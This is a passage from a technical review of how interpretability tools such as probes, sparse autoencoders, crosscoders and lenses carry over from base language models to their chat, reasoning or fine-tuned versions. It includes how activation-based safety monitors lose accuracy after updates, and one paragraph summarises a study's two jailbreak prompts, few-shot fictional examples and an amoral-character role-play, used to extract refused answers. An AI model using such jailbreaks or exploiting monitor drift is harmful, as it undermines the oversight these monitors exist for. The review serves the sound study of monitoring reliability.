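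Ying and colleagues fitted probes on one dataset and tested them on others within the same concept domain. Their weighted measure explained at least 93% of the variation in AUC in every condition, while the ordinary cosine explained as little as 6% in one. The same reasoning should apply to probes moved between checkpoints, though they did not test this. Computing the measure requires labelled examples from the new setting, and an auditor who has those could simply measure the AUC. The measure also worked less well with directions computed from class means, which Tsatsos used for his angles.

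In a preliminary run, Tsatsos also examined checkpoints that other researchers had trained from these bases by reinforcement learning alone. This training had barely changed the models' activations. The average cosine between a prompt's activations before and after training was at least 0.9998, compared with 0.79 to 0.96 for the distilled models, and the frozen probe's AUC changed by at most 0.002. Tsatsos left these checkpoints out of the main study because they had changed too little to show whether a probe still works after a model changes.

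### Words, alarming requests and thresholds

A probe could pass every transfer test by detecting particular words, because every model gets the same prompt. Tsatsos therefore trained classifiers on the text alone. The best one counted sequences of three to five characters and reached an AUC of 0.728 on XSTest, far below the base probes' 0.878 to 0.931. The probes scored higher than this classifier on every test group in every family.

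The probes' advantage over the text classifier was less consistent on OR-Bench, where the classifier scored 0.640 and the probes scored 0.669 to 0.840. For Llama, the margin was only 0.03, and the confidence intervals overlap. The probes that transferred so well were therefore partly detecting wording, at least on some prompts.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) found in *False Sense of Security* that probes trained on ordinary collections of malicious and benign requests depended much more heavily on wording. They had a language model replace the harmful content of malicious prompts with something innocent but keep the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still classified 63% to 92% of the altered prompts as malicious. When Wang and colleagues paraphrased the altered prompts from two of the collections, the probes correctly classified 83%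 to 100% of them as benign. A simple word-count classifier was nearly as accurate as the probes on the original data.

XSTest's matched vocabulary guards against the crudest version of this problem, but Tsatsos's probes still reacted to the appearance of harm. At the default threshold, where the probe puts the probability of "unsafe" at one half, they flagged:

- 59% to 81% of the toxic OR-Bench requests
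- 29% to 42% of the benign requests that sound harmful
- 0% to 3% of ordinary instructions

After Tsatsos moved the probes to the reasoning models, the probes flagged 38% to 68% of the benign but alarming requests. Their AUC on OR-Bench changed by no more than 0.042, so their ranking of requests carried over much better than their threshold did. Shire and Kim found the same pattern between public checkpoints. A filter that wrongly blocks some of these requests on the base model could block most of them on its successor, with little change in AUC.

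Thresholds also failed to carry over between datasets on the same model. A threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic ones in OR-Bench. An operator therefore has to check the threshold on realistic requests even if the model never changes.

### Estimates that chat models refuse to give

In *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025) moved probes that predict numbers. They asked models about attributes of countries, occupations, political leaders and invented people, such as the average IQ in an occupation or the number of hours a politician sleeps. The chat versions of Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Yi-6B refused 63% of these questions on average.

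Shrivastava and Holtzman got answers with two jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a refusal. One put five questions about fictional examples, with answers, before the real question. The other asked the model to play an amoral character. The probes were predicting what the model would say, whether or not it was true, and many of the questions have no reliable answer.

For each country, occupation or person, they gave the model the sentence "This document describes" followed by the name. They recorded the last token's activation and fitted a linear regression to predict the jailbroken answer from it. In Gemma-2-9B, the correlation between prediction and answer was around 0.7 or higher for most attributes. Predictions were noticeably worse for the two smaller models.

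To test transfer, they fitted probes to predict the base models' answers from their activations. The base models answered without a jailbreak. They then applied each probe unchanged to the chat model's activations and compared its predictions with the answers the chat model gave when jailbroken. For many attributes, especially those of countries, the base probe predicted these answers about as well as a probe fitted on the chat model. It did considerably worse on many attributes of political leaders and invented people.

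Those failures are hard to interpret because post-training may have moved the representation, or the chat model may give different answers from the base model. Many attributes whose probes transferred badly were also hard to predict with a probe fitted on the chat model itself. For an invented person, the base model may have no stable estimate for post-training to preserve.

The successful transfers also look slightly better than they are, because Shrivastava and Holtzman report each probe's score at its best layer. The scores are correlations, which ignore constant errors, so a transferred probe that overestimated every IQ by 20 points would score the same. The result supports reusing a base probe to rank countries or occupations, but it is weaker evidence that the probe's estimates are accurate.

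They also asked the chat models to compare pairs, such as which of two occupations has the higher average IQ, and turned the answers into a ranking. In Gemma-2-9B, the probe's predictions had a rank correlation above 0.7 with this ranking for two attributes of occupations, IQ and the percentage of women, which were also the two that transferred best. The model may be drawing on the same information in both tasks, although a correlation can't establish that.

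### Truth, refusal and steering

A probe for a concept that the base model already represents should transfer more easily than one for a concept that post-training introduces. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared the representations of truth and refusal in the base Llama-3.1-8B, an SFT-only version, and the final chat version. Their truth probe used the difference between the mean activations for true and false statements. They trained it on five collections of simple facts and tested it on a sixth.

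On the later models, the base model's truth probe was between 2.3 percentage points less accurate and 3.8 points more accurate than a probe fitted on the later model itself. Accuracy depends on the probe's threshold, so the threshold evidently transferred too. Du and colleagues gave every model four worked examples before each statement. These may have helped by giving the last token the same role in the base and chat models, since every model was about to answer "TRUE" or "FALSE" at that point.

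The refusal direction changed much more. Du and colleagues added refusal directions to the models' activations on harmless requests and counted how often the models refused. The final chat model refused every request with its own direction, but only 8% with the base model's. The SFT version refused 85% with the base model's direction. These results are evidence about steering the models rather than reading their activations. The directions also might not be strictly comparable, because Du and colleagues chose the layer and token that steered best. The base model refused only 21% of harmful requests to begin with, so it had less refusal behaviour to represent.

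A probe can still read a direction even if adding that direction to the model's activations no longer steers the model. In *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM*, Liu and Sreedhar studied reasoning errors such as neglecting base rates in the chat and reasoning versions of Llama-3.1-8B. Adding a probe direction at different strengths moved the chat model's rate of biased answers between 31% and 69%. In the reasoning model, the same method changed the rate by at most 5 percentage points and with no steady trend, although a linear probe could still detect the distinction. Tsatsos's successful transfer of a probe to that reasoning model therefore doesn't show that the old direction would still steer it.

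### Why these probes survived and other monitors went stale

The monitors in Duan's *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* used activations from the final token of a chat-formatted prompt at six fixed layers. Their AUC often fell by 0.05 or more after LoRA training.

The two studies mostly agree on XSTest. Duan's most stable monitor was also trained on XSTest, and its median loss was only 0.005. It lost 0.05 or more in 50 of 630 cases. Even if all 50 were among the 420 fine-tuned cases rather than the quantized ones, the failure rate for fine-tuned cases would be 12%. Most of the failures in the benchmark came from privacy and harmfulness monitors trained on other data, and Tsatsos tested neither kind.

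Neither starting accuracy nor the amount of post-training explains why Tsatsos's probes held up. Their initial AUCs were 0.88 to 0.93, lower than the 0.993 of Duan's XSTest monitor, partly because Tsatsos tested them on kinds of prompt absent from their training data. Because they separated the classes less well, a rotation should have affected them more. Distillation on 800,000 examples is also a heavier intervention than training a small LoRA adapter, so it should have disrupted the probes more.

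The choice of layer probably doesn't matter much. Tsatsos selected layers that separated the classes well, which should favour his probes, but he also applied a simpler method, the difference between class means, at every layer of every successor. Its largest average loss was 0.030, below Duan's threshold for a serious drop.

Token position is a better explanation. Tsatsos averaged over the final tokens of the request, whereas Duan used the position where a chat model is about to answer. Cao and colleagues measured both kinds of position in the same fine-tuned models. When they averaged over all the request's tokens, the frozen probe kept 90% to 102% of its separation. At the last template token, it kept a median of 87% where refusal held and 38% where refusal weakened. This gap appeared in the middle layers and was widest in the last third.

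Cao and colleagues' probes kept high AUCs even there because their starting separation was wide, but the same proportional loss could lower a weaker monitor's AUC much more. If Duan's harmfulness monitor, with its median starting AUC of 0.946, kept the same shares of its separation, the bell-curve formula gives an AUC of 0.92 at a share of 87% and 0.73 at 38%.

Duan's XSTest monitor read the same token as the privacy monitor but stayed much more stable, so position can't be the whole explanation. The concept and the data used to define it also matter. Part of the gap may also come from how the studies count failures. Duan counts each combination of model, layer and update separately, whereas Tsatsos mainly reports averages over eight groups of prompts. The 0.125 loss Tsatsos found on historical events would have counted as a serious drop in Duan's benchmark.

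Running Duan's privacy monitor on Tsatsos's models, once on the request's tokens and once on the last template token, would separate the effect of the concept being detected from the effect of token position. Until someone does this, the safest base probe to reuse is one that is applied to the request's tokens and detects something the base model already represents well. Anyone reusing it would still need to test it on each chat or reasoning version and reset its threshold.

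## Sparse features applied to sibling models

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has tens of thousands of directions that post-training can make inaccurate, compared with one for a linear probe. Most transfer studies have tested how well an SAE trained on the base model reconstructs the post-trained model's activations, rather than whether its feature labels still hold. These SAEs usually reconstruct the activations of chat and mathematics models well, though some fail badly.

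### The first transfer tests

In 2024, four researchers trained SAEs on a middle layer of three base models and on the same layer of each model's chat version. They applied each base model's SAE to its chat version and compared it with the chat version's own SAE. They trained all the SAEs on general text and also used it for the main tests, without chat formatting.

| Chat model | SAE | Active features per token | Loss recovered | Variance explained |
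|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Its own | 101 | 99.01% | 69.2% |
| Mistral-7B | From the base model | 126 | 98.85% | 60.9% |
| Qwen1.5-0.5B | Its own | 27 | 95.75% | 76.1% |
| Qwen1.5-0.5B | From the base model | 18 | 97.64% | 59.2% |
| Gemma v1 2B | Its own | 60 | 99.40% | 79.1% |
| Gemma v1 2B | From the base model | 219 | 25.32% | −1499% |

On Mistral-7B, the base SAE scores nearly perfectly on loss recovered but noticeably worse on variance explained. Loss recovered is insensitive to small differences here because replacing the activations with zeros raises the loss to 10.37, while the loss is 1.78 with the chat model's own SAE and 1.80 with the base SAE.

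In the small Qwen model, which SAE is better depends on the measure. The base SAE recovered more of the loss but explained 17 points less of the variance. Much of what it missed evidently had little effect on the model's next-word prediction, though it could still matter to someone trying to read a concept from the activation.

The base SAE still failed on Gemma after the researchers removed the most unusual tokens. They attributed the failure to the weights, which differ far more between Gemma's base and chat versions than between other fine-tuned models and their bases. All three models had received chat training, yet the base SAE transferred to one with almost no loss and was useless on another, so the domain of post-training can't explain the range of results.

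The figures above exclude tokens with extremely long activation vectors, mostly the beginning-of-text marker and, in Mistral, newlines. These made up at most 0.22% of tokens in any of the models, but the base SAEs reconstructed them very badly. Including them lowered the variance the base SAEs explained from 60.9% to 32.2% on the Mistral chat model and from 59.2% to −160.2% on the Qwen one. The chat models' own SAEs did not have this problem, and briefly training the base SAEs further fixed it.

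### A mathematics model and a Python model

*Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, a course project posted online in 2024, extended the test to two specialised models. These were MetaMath-Mistral-7B, a version of Mistral-7B fine-tuned on mathematics problems, and a version of Gemma v1 2B fine-tuned on Python code. The project applied a public SAE trained on the base model to each fine-tuned model and measured how well the SAE performed on the general text it was trained on.

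| Measure | Mistral base | Mistral, mathematics | Gemma base | Gemma, Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine with the base activations | – | 0.96 | – | 0.67 |
| Variance explained | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.97 | −10.27 |
| Rise in loss caused by the SAE | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.51 | 4.21 |
| Active features per token | 83 | 90 | 54 | 85 |
| Features that never fired | 0.8% | 0.6% | 48.1% | 0.1% |

The base model's sparse features remain usable after training on mathematics but not after training on code. The code training may not be the cause, because the Python model descends from the chat version of Gemma, not directly from the base, and base SAEs already fail on that chat version. In the earlier tests, variance explained on the chat version was −14.99 on the scale used here, and the SAE raised the loss by 6.99, both worse than the figures for the Python model. The SAEs came from different layers, so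 this doesn't show that the Python training made the features more usable, but there is also no sign that it caused the failure.

A fair test of Python training would apply one SAE to the Gemma chat model before and after that training, or compare Python and mathematics models that both descend from Mistral-7B. The existing results allow a rough comparison of mathematics with conversation within the Mistral family. Compared with the base model, variance explained was about 10 points lower in the mathematics model and about 7 points lower in the chat model. Because the two SAEs take activations from different layers, this 3-point difference is too small to attribute to the training domain.

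The project also compared about 1,000 individual features in each pair of models, correlating each feature's strength in the base model with its strength in the fine-tuned model, token by token. The mean correlation was 0.958 for the mathematics model and 0.39 for the Python model. Most of the mathematics model's features therefore still fired on much the same general text, which is better evidence that their labels still apply than any measure of the copy. Even in the Python model, around 10% of the features had a correlation above 0.8. The project did not repeat the test on mathematics problems or Python programs, where specialised training would probably have changed the features most.

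### The effect of the text and the effect of the model

An SAE can do badly on a chat model because the model has changed, or because conversations differ from the text the SAE learned from. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, separated these causes. They trained SAEs on base models from the Gemma-2, Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 families, two sizes of each, at three depths. They then measured the share of variance unexplained in three settings:

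1. the base model reading general text
2. the base model reading conversations
3. the chat model reading conversations

With the model unchanged, switching from general text to conversations raised the unexplained share by about 5 points. Switching from the base model to the chat model added only 2 to 3 points, so the change of text accounted for around two-thirds of the total increase of 7 to 8 points. Changing both at once would have made the whole increase look like an effect of post-training.

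The base SAEs were also about 9 points worse than SAEs trained on the chat models. The chat SAEs were trained on conversations and the base SAEs on general text, so that gap doesn't measure the effect of post-training alone. The chat SAEs were also trained on only a quarter as many tokens, so the gap might have been larger with equal training.

The Qwen2.5 models were an exception, with little loss in any setting. Galichin and colleagues attribute this to the large amount of conversation in the base models' training data. They did not test this explanation, and the Qwen models differ from the rest in many other ways.

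Layer depth seems to affect how well a base model's SAEs work in its tuned version more for some models than for others. *DLM-Scope* (2026) studied Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which fills in masked words over several passes instead of writing from left to right. It inserted SAEs from the base and instruction-tuned versions into the instruction-tuned one. The two performed almost identically at five of the six layers tested, but the base SAE did worse at the deepest.

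### Good copies from different features

One explanation for successful transfer is that post-training hardly changes the activations. Galichin and colleagues tested this by running each base model and its chat version on the same general text and keeping only the tokens where the two activations had a cosine below 0.9. These made up 13% to 17% of tokens, depending on depth. They then calculated the explained ratio:

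explained ratio = ‖x_chat − x̂_chat‖² / ‖x_chat − x_base‖²

where x_chat and x_base are the two models' activations, x̂_chat is the base SAE's copy of x_chat, and both squared distances are averages over tokens. A ratio below 1 means that the SAE's copy is closer to the chat activation than the base activation is. The ratio ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, so the SAEs captured changes that the base activations could not have supplied.

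This test is easier to pass than it looks, because if two activations have a cosine below 0.9, the squared distance between them is at least 19% of the chat activation's squared length (1 − 0.9² = 0.19). Any SAE whose squared error is below 19% of that squared length will therefore score under 1 on these tokens. The result rules out the possibility that the SAE succeeds only where nothing has changed, but it is little evidence that the SAE's features still mean the same thing.

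The second measure, the intersection ratio, compares the sets of active features:

intersection ratio = number of features active in both models ÷ number active in either

The ratio is 1 if all the features that fire are the same and 0 if none of them match. It ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. Each SAE keeps 100 features per token, so a ratio of 0.5 means about 67 of the 100 stayed the same, and a ratio of 0.1 means about 18 did.

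From these results, Galichin and colleagues conclude that chat training mainly causes feature drift, and that the old dictionary still describes the activations. They also found that after chat training, harmful requests activated a largely different set of existing features in Gemma-2-2B, and that these features helped produce refusals.

The low intersection ratios are suggestive but need a control. The weakest feature in the top 100 counts as much as the strongest, so a small disturbance could replace many features while barely changing the overall pattern of features. Adding random noise to the base activations, equal in size to the change from post-training, would show how much turnover to expect from a change of that size alone. The ratios were also measured on the tokens that had changed most. This is probably why they look so much worse than the correlation of 0.958 in the mathematics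 model, which covered all tokens and gave more weight to strong firings.

Accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee correct labels. Suppose an SAE has two features with perpendicular directions, labelled "threat" and "complaint". In the base model, a threatening letter activates the "threat" feature at strength 3. After further training, the same letter activates the "complaint" feature at strength 3 instead. The SAE reconstructs both activations perfectly, so variance explained is 100% before and after, but someone reading the labels would now mistake the threat for a complaint.

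Reinforcement learning on mathematics produced a milder version of this mismatch. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, the share of variance unexplained in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct hardly changed, rising from 0.521 to 0.539, while the overlap between the sets of active features fell to 0.716. The SAE was trained on the original model and all the later checkpoints together, not on the original model alone, so it had an unusually good chance of reconstructing them all. Even at the start, it left more than half the variance unexplained. The formatting features grew stronger, while the features that weakened tended to represent the people, objects and units in a problem.

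A feature's label can still be correct even if the feature fires more or less often in the new model. For example, a feature for units of measurement may fire half as often but still fire only on units. To check the labels, a researcher has to collect the texts that activate each feature most strongly in the new model and see whether the old description fits them. None of the transfer tests above did this systematically.

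### Four kinds of training data

*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) offers the comparison closest to a test of domain. Chopra trained four copies of Gemma 3 1B, an instruction-tuned model, each on data for a different task: natural language inference (judging whether one sentence follows from another), school mathematics, refusing harmful requests, and calling software tools. All four runs used SFT on all the weights with the same settings. Three had 2,000 training examples each, but the tool-calling run had only 50.

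Chopra used public SAEs made for the starting model and kept them frozen. For every token in a set of test examples, he compared the activations and the SAE's feature strengths before and after training. The table gives the average cosine similarities at the end of training, using the largest of three SAE sizes.

| Training data | Activations, layer 22 | Features, layer 7 | Features, layer 13 | Features, layer 22 |
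|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language inference | 0.960 | 0.874 | 0.830 | 0.557 |
| Mathematics | 0.968 | 0.894 | 0.909 | 0.708 |
| Refusal | 0.980 | 0.898 | 0.883 | 0.707 |
| Tool calling (50 examples) | 0.976 | 0.949 | 0.957 | 0.873 |

The activations barely changed direction, but the features changed a good deal, especially in the late layer. The pattern was similar for all three SAE sizes. Activations can have a cosine of 0.96 even after a large change, because they often share a large common component. Suppose every activation is the sum of a common vector of length 10 and a perpendicular, token-specific vector of length 2. If training replaces the token-specific vector with another of the same length that is perpendicular to both, the cosine is still 100/104, or 0.96. An SAE subtracts a constant before computing features, so it can reveal changes that barely affect the raw cosine.

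The results don't support a simple ranking of subjects. Mathematics and refusal training changed the late-layer features by almost exactly the same amount, although mathematics training moved the activations more. Language inference changed the features most, but the differences between tasks were small early in training. After 400 examples, the late-layer cosines were 0.740 for language inference, 0.793 for mathematics and 0.762 for refusal. Tool-calling training appears to have had a mild effect mainly because there was so little tool-calling data.

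Chopra also tested each model on text from its own task, such as mathematics problems for the mathematics model and harmful requests for the refusal model. The differences between rows could therefore come from the test text as well as the training. Running all four models on all four sets of text would separate the two effects. Each task had only one training run, so the size of chance differences is unknown.

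Chopra argues that safety training is unusual in affecting early layers. He split the change in activations into its main directions, added each to the original activations, and counted how many features switched on or off. At layer 7, the refusal model had three directions that switched exceptionally many features, while the other models had one each. But the overall similarity of features at that layer was slightly higher in the refusal model than in the mathematics and language inference models. Each model was trained only once, so the difference between three directions and one is not enough to outweigh that result.

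*SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) found that supervised training of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics alone mainly shifted a small subset of SAE features. This is compatible with Chopra's low cosine similarities, since large changes in a few strong features can lower the cosine similarity of the whole feature list.

### One frozen SAE for mathematics and code

*SAEPO* (2026) applied a base SAE to a model as it changed during reinforcement learning. Ordinary GRPO gives every token in an answer the same credit. SAEPO instead compares each token's SAE features with those of tokens in other answers to the same problem, and gives more credit to tokens that resemble ones in correct answers. The method therefore needs features that remain informative as the model learns.

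A single SAE trained on educational web text was used for both mathematics and code in Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Before reinforcement learning, the average cosine similarity between an activation and the SAE's reconstruction was 0.957 on mathematics and 0.952 on code, so the SAE began with no real disadvantage on either subject. However, a large component common to the activations could also inflate these scores.

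After 250 steps of mathematics training, models trained with SAEPO averaged 39.3% on six mathematics tests, compared with 36.0% for ordinary GRPO, over three random seeds. Using raw activations instead of SAE features gave a lower score in a single-seed comparison. The frozen features evidently kept some useful information, at least over a run of this length. But the method only requires that similar tokens activate similar features, so it could work even if the features' labels had become wrong.

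### One dictionary for two models

Because separately trained SAEs may learn different dictionaries, comparing them can't easily show what post-training added. A crosscoder avoids this by learning one dictionary for both models. It reads the two models' activations for the same token and computes one list of feature strengths f. It then uses that list to copy both activations:

x̂_base = Σ fⱼ bⱼ + constant

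x̂_chat = Σ fⱼ cⱼ + constant

Each feature j has a single strength fⱼ but two directions, bⱼ in the base model and cⱼ in the chat model. If bⱼ is near zero and cⱼ is large, the feature helps reconstruct only the chat model's activations, and researchers have interpreted such features as concepts that chat training introduced.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that many of these features are artefacts of how the crosscoder learns. The standard training objective adds a penalty to the squared copying error:

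penalty = λ Σ fⱼ (‖bⱼ‖ + ‖cⱼ‖)

The sparsity penalty can erase a feature from the crosscoder's description of the model where that feature is weaker, a problem called complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.2 in the base model, with feature activation f = 1 and penalty weight λ = 0.5. For the chat model, minimising (1 − c)² + 0.5c gives a decoder length of c = 0.75. For the base model, the decoder length b minimises (0.2 − b)² + 0.5b, and the best value that isn't negative is b = 0. The concept then looks unique to the chat model, although the base model represents it too.

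The other problem, latent decoupling, arises because the penalty for one shared feature equals the combined penalty for a base-only feature and a chat-only feature that fire together. Training therefore doesn't favor the shared feature, and the crosscoder may represent one concept twice, or represent it in the base model with a combination of other features.

To find such cases, Minder and colleagues took each supposedly chat-only feature and calculated what multiple of it best helped explain the base model's activations. In a crosscoder for Gemma-2-2B, most of the 3,176 supposedly chat-only features were not specific to the chat model. Earlier claims that post-training creates many new features are therefore doubtful if they rest on this kind of crosscoder.

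To fix this, they replace the penalty with BatchTopK, which allows a fixed average number of active features per token. Describing one concept with two features now counts twice toward that number, and training no longer rewards the crosscoder for shrinking a direction to zero. This version found more features that were truly specific to the chat model, including features for several kinds of refusal, for false statements by the user, and for questions about the model's own experiences. About 40% of the chat-only features fired mainly on the template tokens that mark turns in a conversation, where Cao and colleagues also found the most damage to probes.

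Even the improved crosscoder can't show whether post-training creates concepts or reuses old ones. It uses the same feature strengths for both models, so if an old direction starts to fire on harmful requests only in the chat model, the crosscoder may need a separate chat-only feature to describe the change. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish a new feature from an existing one that fires in new contexts, so their results are compatible with feature drift.

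A crosscoder's list of new features is also incomplete, even if every entry is correct, because the crosscoder misses much of what changed. Replacing the base model's activations with ones based on the crosscoder's chat features removed 59% of the difference in next-word predictions between the base and chat models over whole responses, and 78% over the first few tokens. Over whole responses, using the part of the chat activations that the crosscoder failed to reproduce removed slightly more of the difference than using the part it reproduced.

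*Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses crosscoders to compare training methods on the same mathematical reasoning data. The researchers trained separate copies of Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B with SFT and with reinforcement learning. For each feature, they computed the trained model's share of the total direction length, so 0.5 means the base and trained models use the feature equally and 1 means it belongs only to the trained model. SFT produced many features with shares above 0.8, while reinforcement learning produced few. They found the same pattern in a Llama model and with a crosscoder that covered the base, SFT and reinforcement-learning models together.

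Since the data were identical, the difference can't come from the subject. The result also agrees with Elcock and colleagues, who found that SFT compressed concept directions more than reinforcement learning did. But Shi and colleagues used the kind of penalty that creates false chat-only features. A method that makes many existing concepts stronger or weaker would produce more of these false features, so the result is stronger evidence for a larger change under SFT than for the creation of new features.

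They also report that the most distinctive features settled early during SFT but kept changing during reinforcement learning. That comparison uses a separately trained crosscoder for each checkpoint, and they note elsewhere that features from separate crosscoders aren't directly comparable. Some of the change may therefore reflect differences between the crosscoders.

### The domain of the SAE

The domain an SAE is trained on can affect legibility even if the model never changes. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained SAEs on activations from the 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma-2 models, using about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers. They compared these SAEs with public ones of similar dictionary size and sparsity that were trained on broad text.

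On medical text, the specialised SAEs explained 15% to 20% more variance than the broad SAE. Their features were also more specific. One responded to infectious mononucleosis and another to the sense of taste, whereas several of the broad SAE's features on the same material responded to common words such as "often" and "used". An SAE has a limited number of features, and one trained on broad text uses most of them for patterns that are common in all kinds of text.

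This gain came without post-training the model, and it appears considerably larger than the 2 to 3 points that Galichin and colleagues attribute to chat training. The two figures come from different models, texts and SAEs, so they can only be compared roughly. Still, if a broad SAE works poorly on a medical model's answers, having too few medical features in the SAE is at least as plausible a cause as a change in the model.

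The specialised SAEs had an advantage in these tests because the medical text came from the same uniformly formatted collection as their training data. A narrow SAE may also be useless outside its subject. *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* (2025) avoids this problem by keeping the general SAE and adding a second, domain-specific one that learns to reconstruct what the first misses. The second SAE improved reconstruction on the specialised text and had a negligible effect on general text.

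*SAEPO* provides some evidence of the same effect for mathematics. An SAE trained on the model's own mathematics solutions led to an average test score of 40.1%, while the SAE trained on web text led to 38.7% to 39.8%, depending on the random seed. The mathematics SAE had only one run, so its advantage may be due to chance.

An SAE's training procedure can matter more than the model it is applied to. *Breaking the Block* (2025) compared three procedures for training SAEs on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics. At layer 12, the average squared error of the worst procedure was about 28 times that of the best. Someone who had tried only the worst procedure could reasonably but wrongly have concluded that mathematics training had made the model hard to read.

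To measure how code training affects how well an SAE works, a researcher can run the same SAE on the same programs in the base model and the code model. If the SAE reconstructs activations poorly even in the base model, it lacks features for code. If it reconstructs them poorly only in the code model, training has changed the activations in ways the SAE's features can't describe. If it reconstructs them well in both, the researcher still has to check each feature's label against the programs that activate it in the code model.

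## Reading activations as words in differently trained models

Researchers have to recheck an SAE's feature labels after every model update. Lenses don't need this check because they turn an activation directly into words from the model's vocabulary. Newer translators turn it into sentences. Of the three methods, lenses are the least tested on sibling checkpoints, and most of the recent evidence comes from the sentence translators.

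### How post-training can change a lens reading

The logit lens multiplies an activation by the model's output matrix, so a change to that matrix can change the lens's output even if the activation stays the same. Suppose a toy model has two-coordinate activations and a two-word vocabulary, and that we ignore the rescaling step. At a middle layer, the base model and a version trained on code both produce the activation (2, 1) for the same prompt.

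| Word | Row in the base model's matrix | Base logit | Row in the code model's matrix | Code logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| total | (1, 0) | 2.0 | (0.8, 0) | 1.6 |
| sum | (0.5, 0.5) | 1.5 | (0.5, 1) | 2.0 |

The base model's lens gives "total" a probability of 62%, while the code model's lens gives "sum" 60%. A researcher can find the cause by applying both output matrices to both models' activations. Here the reading changes only when the matrix changes, so the difference comes from the output step, not the middle layer.

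A lens can also keep working where a frozen probe might fail. If training rotates every activation and the output matrix rotates to match, the lens gives the same words as before. But one matrix can't match different rotations at different depths. The concept direction that Nabi measured rotated much further in the middle layers than near the end, so a lens might still give the wrong words for middle-layer activations.

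Post-training can also move the layer at which the answer appears. Kongmanee (2025), in *Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers in Language Models*, used the logit lens to find the layer where the right answer first becomes the top word and the layer from which it stays on top. When a question came with several documents, the gap between these layers was widest when the relevant document was in the middle. The prompt alone can therefore move the layer where the answer settles, so a fair comparison of sibling models has to use the same prompt.

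Suppose an answer settles at layer 20 in a base model and at layer 26 in its mathematics version. A lens at layer 22 would find the answer only in the base model. The mathematics version may still encode it there in a form that the output matrix doesn't decode. Kongmanee notes that this applies to lenses in general, since an answer may be decodable even when a lens reads it poorly.

Finally, training can change the language of the intermediate steps. Early checkpoints of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, studied five such answers with a tool that describes activations in sentences. The descriptions mentioned the language of the answer well before the model began writing in it, and rarely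 mentioned other foreign languages. The team later found supervised training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the response had not. The likely cause was therefore an error in preparing the data, regardless of its subject.

### From LLaMA to Vicuna

In the best-known transfer test of a lens, Belrose and colleagues (2023) trained a tuned lens on the base model LLaMA 13B and applied its corrections to Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA, using Vicuna's own output matrix. They compared the result with a lens trained on Vicuna. They found no significant difference on conversations from a dataset about helpful and harmless answers. On general text, the transferred lens's KL divergence from Vicuna's final prediction was at most 0.3 bits per byte higher than that of the lens trained on Vicuna, and the transferred lens still did much better than the logit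 lens.

A token of English text is about four bytes long, so 0.3 bits per byte is more than one bit per token, which is not negligible. The tie on conversations is also weaker evidence than it looks, because both lenses learned from general text, so the Vicuna lens was at its best there rather than on conversations. With only one pair of models, the test can't separate the effects of conversation data, training method and amount of training. Vicuna also wasn't trained with reinforcement learning.

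Belrose and colleagues also applied lenses trained on one layer of Pythia 12B to other layers. The lenses lost less accuracy when the two layers had more similar covariance matrices (rank correlation −0.78). Comparing covariance matrices between checkpoints might therefore be a quick way to predict whether a lens will lose accuracy when reused, but they did not try this.

### Later work on lenses

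Research since then has produced many new lenses but few comparisons of sibling models. *the logit lens zoo* (mischief, 2026) describes many of these variants. One of the most prominent is the Jacobian lens. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced it to find concepts that a model is ready to put into words but may never write. The lens estimates how a small change at one layer affects the final layer on average, and uses that estimate to translate activations into words.

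The average can be noisy. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved it by grouping similar activations, estimating the effect for each group, and giving little weight to groups that produce poor readings. The result is still one linear map per layer. Because this map comes from the model's own later layers, post-training can change a Jacobian lens reading by changing those layers, even if the activation and the output matrix stay the same. A logit lens reading would not change in that case. A researcher can recompute the map for each checkpoint without labels, but then has to work out whether a new reading comes from a change in the activation, the later layers, or the output matrix.

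*On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* (2025) used tuned lenses on five models, including both Llama-3-8B and its chat version, to test whether wrong answers settle at later layers than right ones. Across models and datasets, 97% of the correlations were positive, but 80% were below 0.30. A correlation of 0.30 accounts for only 9% of the variation, so a late-settling answer is usually a weak sign of an error. These correlations don't show whether chat training made the lens more or less accurate.

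Legibility can differ greatly between model families even when the added training is the same. In *LATENTLENS*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) connected image encoders to three language models and trained only the connector. They then used the logit lens to read the activations for image patches. In OLMo-7B, the share of readings that an AI judge found interpretable rose to between 60% and 80% in the later layers. Llama 3 showed no such rise with two of the three image encoders.

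A low score may also reflect a weakness of the logit lens. Across 15 image-reading models and all layers, it made an average of 24% of the activations interpretable. Krojer and colleagues' own method, which searches a large collection of captions for the most similar activations, made 68% interpretable. That collection has to be rebuilt for each language model, which took them about 13 hours.

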